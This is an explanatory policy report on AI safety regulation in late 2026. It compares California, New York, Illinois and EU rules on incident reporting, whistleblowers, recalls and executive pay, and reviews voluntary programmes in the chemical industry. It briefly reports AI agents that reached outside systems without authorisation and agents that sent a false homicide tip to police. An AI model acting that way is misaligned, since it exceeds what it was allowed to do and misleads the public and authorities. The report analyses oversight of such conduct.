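# Voluntary and mandatory AI safety measures: recalls, incident deadlines, whistleblower protection and executive pay

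## The four measures and the laws that now apply

Product recalls, incident-reporting deadlines, whistleblower protection and safety-linked executive pay are four ways to make a company act on dangers it might otherwise ignore or hide. Governments and companies developed them for cars, medicines, banks and listed firms. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have begun to apply some of them to frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People disagree about how much the law should require of these companies. A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. A mandatory measure is a legal duty that an authority can enforce.

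*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026, and that by November the European Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents. Some developers were by then asking for binding rules, and both OpenAI and Anthropic approved of a new safety law in Illinois, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

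### What the measures are

In a recall, a company takes back, repairs or disables a product that users already have. When a carmaker learns that its airbags can burst, it writes to the owners, and dealers replace the part for free. In a withdrawal, the maker stops further supply but leaves sold units with their owners. Software companies can also do a rollback, replacing a deployed model with an earlier version. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can do any of this centrally. This is harder with an open-weight model, because the developer has published the trained parameters and anyone may have copied them to a machine the developer cannot reach.

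An incident deadline requires a company to tell an authority, or the people affected, about a harmful event within a fixed time. Data-breach notices are a familiar example. If an intruder copies a hospital's patient records, the hospital must notify the regulator and often the patients, sometimes before it knows how the intruder got in. The reporting clock is the time allowed between discovering the incident and reporting it. US state AI laws call an event that must be reported a "critical safety incident", and the EU calls it a "serious incident". Some rules also set a deadline for the response, such as a follow-up report on the cause and the repair.

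Whistleblower protection forbids employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger. For example, a bank employee who tells the banking regulator that colleagues are hiding losses has a legal claim if the bank dismisses her for it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects only "covered employees", defined as those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger in the course of other work may have to rely on general employment law.

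Safety-linked pay makes part of an executive's pay depend on the company's safety record. After a fatal refinery explosion, for instance, the board might cut the chief executive's bonus for the year. If the company has already awarded the bonus, it needs a clawback, which recovers pay after misconduct, error or harm comes to light. At an AI company, the measure would affect the people who decide whether to launch early or test for another month.

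### From private promise to government order

Safety measures range from voluntary to mandatory, and much of what frontier developers now do lies somewhere in between. A private promise is the most voluntary kind. A company decides not to release any model until it has passed a certain test, but can drop the rule without anyone outside noticing. A public promise to a government, such as those AI companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, is harder to abandon because officials and journalists can compare it with what the company does. A company that breaks such a promise loses some of its reputation, but no authority can enforce the promise itself.

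California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The act, whose text the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters), the response to incidents, and the dangers of the developer's internal use of its models. The developer largely chooses what to write on each topic, because the act sets no capability threshold and prescribes no particular safeguard. But a large developer that breaks its own framework is liable to a civil penalty, under a provision that Kodama and Chen quote in *Frontier AI safety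 regulations* (2026).

A developer that makes precise, demanding promises faces more liability than one that writes in generalities, so the law gives companies some reason to promise little. A developer may also rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change with a justification, which at least makes any weakening visible.

California's legislators explained in the act's findings why they went beyond voluntary frameworks. They wrote that the major developers had already adopted these as a best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's legislators used almost the same sentence in the bill amending their own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York State Senate, 2026).

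For other duties, the law itself sets the content. In California, an incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York and Illinois also require a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file that identifies the company and its main owners.

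The most mandatory measure is a direct government order. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The most drastic kind of order is a stop order, a binding order to halt a model's training, use or release. New York's RAISE Act doesn't include this power, and the state's attorney general can only sue for civil penalties. The Leadership Now Project, a group of American business leaders, has proposed giving the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

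Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it binds every company whose model is powerful enough and reaches the EU market. The Code sets out steps a company can take to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, while Meta declined to sign.

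A company that does not sign the Code must show the Commission that it meets the Act's requirements by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen also quote, suggest that the company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. According to the guidelines, it may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, will understand less about how it complies. Refusing to sign therefore does not change the company's legal duty and probably makes proving compliance more work.

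### The laws in December 2026

Four laws set safety duties specifically for frontier developers, but two have not yet taken effect. The scope and dates below come from METR's comparison, last updated on 28 July 2026, and the texts of the state acts.

| Law | Who is covered | Risks in scope | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; autonomous cyberattacks or serious crimes; or a model's escape from control | 1 January 2026 |
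| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Same as California | 1 January 2027; frameworks and independent audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and deployed in the EU, with no revenue threshold; the AI Office can exempt models above the line or include models below it | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | 2 August 2025 for the duties; 2 August 2026 for enforcement |

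An operation is a single arithmetic step, and the number of operations used in training is a rough proxy for a model's capability. The state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) as well as the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it also covers models trained with less computation.

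American developers that pass the compute threshold fall into two tiers by revenue. Those that earn less than $500 million must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model. Large developers must also have a framework. The revenue figure includes affiliates, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company counts as large. These definitions may change, since California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update them.

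The states' shared definition of catastrophic risk requires the deaths or damage to arise from a single incident, so thousands of small, unrelated frauds would probably fall outside it. A cyberattack qualifies if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs each step of an attack with a model's help would probably not meet that condition. The EU's "cyber offence" heading has no such condition in METR's summary. The state definition also excludes information already public in a similar form and lawful activity of the federal government. New York excludes falls in the value of equity from the damage count, so a stock-market loss alone could not reach the $1 billion threshold. Only the European list includes harmful manipulation.

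California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the first version of RAISE that December and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three closely matched acts as a de facto national standard because developers offer their models nationwide.

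The main change in Europe since July is that enforcement has begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A month earlier, the EU had passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, that postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. But the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

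All four laws require incident reporting. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers in their frontier AI acts, and the EU protects them through its general whistleblowing directive. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although METR's table lists its obligations as the same as California's apart from a more detailed framework and faster reporting. METR's summary lists no duty to tie executives' pay to safety under any of the four laws, and no duty to recall a model under the three state laws. Recalls and safety-linked pay at American frontier developers therefore still depend mostly on the developers' own policies.

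Congress could still pre-empt the state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. The main attempts to override them over the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

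Trahan has since changed her position, and on 19 November she released an outline under which state laws more protective than the federal act would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Each state act lets a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, once the state has approved that rule for this purpose. Illinois will approve one only if it also requires independent audits.

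## Arguments for and against making safety duties mandatory

The first argument for legal duties is that, without them, a company's incentives will usually lead it to spend less on safety than the public would want. This can happen even when its managers are honest and take the danger seriously.

### Why companies may take too little care

Much of the harm from a dangerous product can fall on people who neither made it nor bought it. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to cancel operations. The patients bear the loss, though they may never have used the model, and the developer keeps its subscription fee. Economists call this kind of loss an externality. A company that counts only its own costs and revenue will stop testing once another week of it costs more than it brings in, even if that week would have spared the patients a far larger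 loss.

Lawsuits can make developers pay for some of the harm they cause. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a federal law that a former government official published in October 2025, would leave redress to the common law, the judge-made rules on negligence and similar wrongs. It would require developers to disclose how they assess risk but would not regulate how they build models. However, courts act mostly after the harm, and victims must show that the model caused it. The damage from a catastrophe could also exceed what the developer owns. If a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its owners lose no more than if it had caused $50 billion.

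Buyers can't easily reward safety because they can't see it. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but she can't find out how well the developer guards the model's weights or how the model behaves when nobody is monitoring it. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes the same problem in the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for the good one, so sellers have little reason to offer it.

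In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that reputation can partly make up for this. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, and the approach works only for practices that recruits can see from outside.

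Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend another month testing a new model. If both test, each earns $100 million from the launch. If only one tests, the other reaches customers first and earns $150 million, while the company that tested earns $60 million. If neither tests, accidents put some customers off and each earns $90 million. Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn $90 million. A rule requiring both to test would raise their earnings to $100 million each.

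According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

Developers could agree to slow down, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies could start building public confidence without an antitrust exemption or new legislation (Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Both can be right, because a company can invite auditors in on its own, while two companies that jointly delay their products risk a competition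 case.

Finally, a company can drop a promise when it becomes hard to keep. It usually makes the promise when keeping it is easy, and the pressure comes later, when a rival has launched a better model or investors expect faster growth. Public safety may also depend on every developer keeping its promise. If each of five developers has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five will is 59%. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's similar argument that one company's failure could endanger the public even if most of the others follow safety standards.

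### When a penalty changes the decision

A law leaves the temptation in place but can make it unprofitable. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money complies when

p × F > G

where p is the probability that an authority detects and punishes the breach, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from the breach.

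In the example of the two developers, a company can gain $50 million by skipping its own tests if its rival runs them. Suppose the penalty is $200 million and the chance of detection is 10%. The expected penalty is then $20 million, so the company nets $30 million on average by breaking the rule.

Detecting a breach requires someone inside the company to recognise it, that person to report it, and the authority to prove it. If the chances of these are 80%, 25% and 50%, the probability of detection is their product, 10%. A whistleblower law mainly affects the chance of a report. If protection from dismissal raises that chance from 25% to 75%, the probability of detection rises to 30% and the expected penalty to $60 million, so the company now does better by testing. A larger fine can achieve the same result, as can smaller increases in both the fine and the probability of detection.

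| Change in the law (invented figures) | Probability of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | More profitable choice when the gain is $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $200 million | $20 million | Breach |
| Whistleblower protection | 30% | $200 million | $60 million | Comply |
| Larger fine | 10% | $600 million | $60 million | Comply |
| Some of both | 20% | $300 million | $60 million | Comply |

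Penalties and whistleblower protection can both fail to enforce a safety duty. If launching early were worth $2 billion, even with a 30% chance of detection the penalty would have to be nearly $7 billion for the expected loss to match the gain. A company can't pay a fine larger than its assets, and an executive may care little about a penalty that will probably arrive after he has left. Whistleblower protection achieves nothing if nobody notices the breach or the authority has no staff to follow up the report.

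Breaking a voluntary commitment can seriously hurt the reputation of a company that markets itself on safety, but only if outsiders learn of the breach. No penalty can deter a company that doesn't know it is breaking a rule, although the threat of one may lead it to check more carefully.

### Objections to compulsion

Regulators usually know less about a product than the company that makes it. An AI developer has the model, the training records and the engineers. Amodei concedes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this gap in knowledge often makes regulation both ineffective and burdensome. Incident reports, outside testers and whistleblowers narrow the gap by getting information out of the company, but they can't supply knowledge that nobody has.

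Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably predict a model's dangers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes their fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right about the science, voluntary testing is no more reliable than mandatory testing, so their argument supports tighter limits on development rather than leaving the companies alone.

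Rules can also lock in methods that are still immature. Amodei says Anthropic has run into this several times with its frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He warns that when a company writes a rigid list of requirements for future models, items that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while serious risks turn out to be missing from the list. A company can revise its own policy quickly, but a legislature may take years to amend a law. He says this is why Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, citing the hacking abilities of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model.

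Legislators can avoid part of this problem by specifying the duty but not the method, as California did when it let developers write their own frameworks. But a vague duty is hard to enforce. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game. Nobody has shown how to leave room for new methods without also leaving some room for evasion.

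Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that companies would do only what the law requires. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes him warning of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies satisfy the government "as opposed to competing on safety". He was criticising a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to limit or disable a model.

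His objection matters only to the extent that companies compete on safety, and buyers can see little of the safety work that companies would be competing on. Anthropic's response to California's law gives some evidence for each side. It wrote a separate compliance framework for the state and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which thezvi takes as a sign that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real". So a legal document can become a formality, but the law did not lead Anthropic to abandon its own policy. Anthropic advertises its caution, though, so its response is a poor guide to how other companies would behave.

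Amodei's answer is to keep negligence law in force, so that a company could still be liable for harm after meeting every statutory requirement. This would give companies a reason to exceed the legal minimum, but only to the extent that lawsuits are effective.

Another common objection is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies, because much of the cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose audits, lawyers and reports cost $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, warn that without start-ups "large, deep-pocketed incumbents will control the market". They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups. They want the law to focus on harmful uses of AI, but they also support a national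 transparency standard for models.

Applying the duties only to companies above a certain size answers most of this objection. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, would require continuing assessment by a licensed organisation only for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Those thresholds are far above any start-up's revenue and spending.

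The newsletter's stronger point is that a shortage of qualified assessors could hold up work as a ban would. If only three firms qualified to inspect bridges and every appointment took nine months, for example, construction would be delayed. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the market for assessors every year. That would reveal a shortage but not end it. High thresholds are also a problem because a company below them could still build a dangerous model.

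American law does not bind a Chinese developer that serves Chinese customers. Thierer argues that strict rules could therefore put American companies at a disadvantage, and he cites commercial drones, where the United States demanded years of approvals and China came to dominate the market. This is a single case, and cheap Chinese manufacturing is another plausible cause. The objection is also much weaker for duties that take little time away from development, such as filing incident reports and protecting employees who report dangers, than for mandatory tests and waiting periods, which can take months.

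Such a delay matters more if the American lead over China is small. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Mathur wants the law to bar developers from using a new, much more capable model to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days. That wait would equal between about a sixth of the lead (60 days out of 12 months) and half of it (90 days out of six months). The actual loss should be smaller, because the company could still sell the model and use it for safety research. But the wait would recur with each major advance.

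Amodei argues that stricter export controls on technology would preserve American companies' lead and give them room to be cautious, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His argument depends on those controls working, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to evade them.

The last objection is that an official who can stop a dangerous model can also threaten a company for political reasons. Thierer calls a government kill switch over information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". President Trump gave some substance to this worry in October 2026, when he posted that the White House would regard anyone who did not use his preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence", as "THE ENEMY!", according to *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles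 Times.

Amodei would limit the power to block models to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also asks for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The FRONTIER Act would provide administrative review and limited court review of emergency restrictions. These safeguards are weakest in an emergency, when an order takes effect before a judge has looked at the evidence. Developers now replace their models so quickly that a company could win its case after the model has lost most of its value. This is a real objection to stop orders and licences, but a weak one to reporting deadlines and whistleblower protection, which give officials no power to take a product off the market.

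### How voluntary and mandatory measures affect each other

Companies often adopt voluntary measures because they expect a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, campaigners who want regulation must spend money and effort to get it, so an industry can improve its conduct just enough that campaigning no longer seems worthwhile.

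If a law would cost an industry $100 million a year and has a 60% chance of passing, the industry would gain by spending anything up to $60 million a year on voluntary measures that kept the law from passing. The public would get less safety than the law would have required, but would get it sooner and without a political fight, so both sides could be better off. Maxwell and his colleagues found support for this theory in American data on toxic emissions, which fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups.

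The theory implies that companies will do less voluntarily once legislation becomes less likely. A federal law that overrode the states' AI laws without replacing them could therefore weaken the companies' voluntary programmes too.

The timing of AI developers' recent promises fits this account. Anthropic and OpenAI promised further safety measures in the autumn of 2026, after a summer of incidents. Amodei's November essay appeared as Anthropic was preparing for Democrats to take control of Congress in January, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Sincere alarm about the incidents would also explain the timing, so the dates alone don't establish the companies' motives.

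In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator start with persuasion and move to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence if the company refuses to cooperate. They drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. Punishing every lapse makes willing companies defensive and secretive. But persuasion works because companies know that penalties could follow, and a regulator that never goes beyond it invites less willing companies to cheat.

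The European Union now has most of this kind of pyramid for AI, from requests for information up to restrictions on market access. New York's version stops at civil penalties. The White House's voluntary accord with developers has only the bottom layer.

Ayres and Braithwaite also described "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and the state punishes breaches. California's law is close to this, except that no regulator has to approve the company's rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, released with Amodei's June essay, likewise suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and adapt it as models become more capable.

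However, gradual escalation takes time. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". A regulator may still be writing warning letters about one model when the company releases the next. Escalation also relies on learning from small breaches, which doesn't help if the first serious breach is a catastrophe. The theory is therefore a weak argument for starting with persuasion alone on the gravest risks.

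### Who wants what in late 2026

The Trump administration prefers voluntary action. Trump told reporters in September that he was "seeing tremendous self-policing", and he has argued that heavy regulation would endanger economic growth and the US position in the race with China. His administration also cancelled a requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government.

The White House called notification and remediation "not optional" after Anthropic revealed that its agents had sent a false tip about a homicide to a Philadelphia police website, the Associated Press reported. But the White House did not directly answer questions about how it would monitor AI companies' promises.

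Amodei wants considerably more. His June essay compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, prompt reports of safety incidents, and government power to block or reverse a release. The accompanying framework added whistleblower protections and civil penalties for false statements, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. On 30 November he set out five principles for legislation, which Mathur and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarise:

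1. Developers would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.
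4. A new and significantly more capable model could not help improve future models for 60 to 90 days. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.
5. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The main change since June is that the government's power would now cover models that are never released to the public. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. But he rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

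OpenAI also supports national rules, though its published proposals are less specific about enforcement. Altman said in September that the company welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements for the whole industry. In an essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They also proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each successive capability threshold. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that they presented these as shared standards that would keep cautious companies from losing ground to others. Such standards could be set by law or by voluntary agreement among the companies.

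Opinion in the states does not simply follow party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He opposes a proposed three-year federal override of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for one national standard, saying that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most.

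Many critics see the leading companies' proposals as a way to protect their position. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that accusation as soon as the June essay appeared. Hot Air, a conservative site, claims that the outside evaluators would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, has a similar concern that companies can put pressure on any evaluator they hire. Rules on who licenses and pays the evaluators would address much of this criticism, while removing the duty to undergo evaluation would leave the companies to judge themselves.

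In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages recklessness, but objects to letting the head of the company winning the race decide how to regulate it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think slowing down is not enough, and have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal regulations are in place.

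Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, approves of much of Amodei's November essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. The company says it helped pass the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock says it has backed only one bill in Congress, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Common Dreams reports that he proposes that someone draft the strong federal bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

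## What voluntary safety programmes achieved in other industries

Several industries have run voluntary safety or environmental programmes long enough for researchers to check the results. Members of the American chemical industry's programme cut pollution no faster than other companies, though they may have had fewer serious accidents. European carmakers did not cut carbon dioxide emissions as much as they had promised. American carmakers largely kept a promise to fit automatic brakes. Nuclear operators became much safer, but they also answered to a regulator that could shut their plants.

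### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

If companies that joined a programme were safer than those that did not, the difference may not be due to the programme. Companies choose whether to join, and the ones that do may have been safer from the start, a problem known as selection bias.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 well-run plants, of which 1 in 100 has a serious accident each year, and 1,000 badly run plants, of which 4 in 100 do. The trade association starts a safety programme that hands out certificates and changes nothing else. Joining is easy for a well-run plant, so 800 of them join, along with 200 badly run ones.

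| Invented figures | Well-run plants | Badly run plants | Accidents a year | Accidents per 100 plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 800 | 200 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 1.6 |
| Non-members | 200 | 800 | 2 + 32 = 34 | 3.4 |

Members have less than half the accident rate of non-members, and the association can truthfully advertise this, although its programme has prevented nothing.

The bias can also make an effective programme look ineffective. If badly run plants join to improve their image, the two rows swap places, so members have 3.4 accidents per 100 plants and non-members have 1.6. A programme that then halved its members' accidents would bring them down to 1.7, still slightly above the non-members' rate.

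Researchers can partly correct for this by following each company before and after it joins, by matching members with similar non-members, or by finding an "instrument", a factor that pushes companies to join but has no other effect on their safety. All of these methods rest on assumptions that a randomised experiment would avoid, but researchers cannot randomly assign companies to a programme they are free to refuse.

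### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade body, created Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no minimum amount, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year in a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade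 later it had never done so.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

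On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a twentieth of the typical spread between firms each year. When the researchers compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms switched (membership grew only from 130 to 160), so this second test relied on little data. The results are good evidence that the programme had no large benefit, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

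The industry's toxic emissions fell by almost half over the period. The association could easily have presented this as a success for Responsible Care, even though its members kept cutting emissions at their old pace after 1990 and only non-members sped up. Lenox later attributed the overall fall mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

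King and Lenox also found that the firms that joined polluted more than others in the same line of business. This fits the idea that some companies join to shield themselves from criticism, though members may have reported their emissions more honestly.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger thought the earlier study's production figures were too unreliable and its correction for selection too weak. In their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used the circumstances of a firm's other plants as an instrument for membership. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, but that pressure does not itself make its Louisiana plant cleaner. They too found no reduction in pollution among members. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution,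 adjusted for plant size, was 7–9% higher than that of comparable plants.

The programme looks better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. As an instrument for membership, they used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that federal law already required it to control. A high share made joining cheaper, because the firm had to clean up anyway, but it should have had little direct effect on accidents, because equipment for filtering exhaust air does little to prevent explosions or falls.

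The 69% is probably too high. The researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that before any correction, members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The 69% fall depends on an estimate that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. It is also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the benefit shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Given the members' actual rate, that would be a fall of a little under 30%, which would still prevent many deaths and injuries.

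Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why accidents might fall when pollution did not. An accident costs the company money in liability and insurance, and closer attention from managers can prevent many accidents. Under Responsible Care, chief executives signed the annual reports and faced questions from their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the company may save nothing by emitting less of a pollutant that the law does not limit.

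From 2005, the association required members to obtain certification from an outside body. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared accident trends at 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) also found no significant effect on emissions. Serious accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement could go undetected. Still, these results count against the common assumption that outside auditors are enough to fix a weak voluntary programme.

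After the Bhopal disaster, an accident at one chemical company did more damage to the others than before, which worried the industry. Responsible Care seems to have helped with this. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the damage to other companies shrank once the industry had its programme. The public and investors apparently gave members credit for the programme even though it had not made them cleaner.

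### The government's 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Unlike Responsible Care, the 33/50 programme had numerical goals: 33% below the 1988 level by 1992 and 50% below it by 1995 (*A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, Resources). Companies that took part received public recognition but no leniency. The EPA called participation "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008), meaning that it would inspect participants and non-participants alike.

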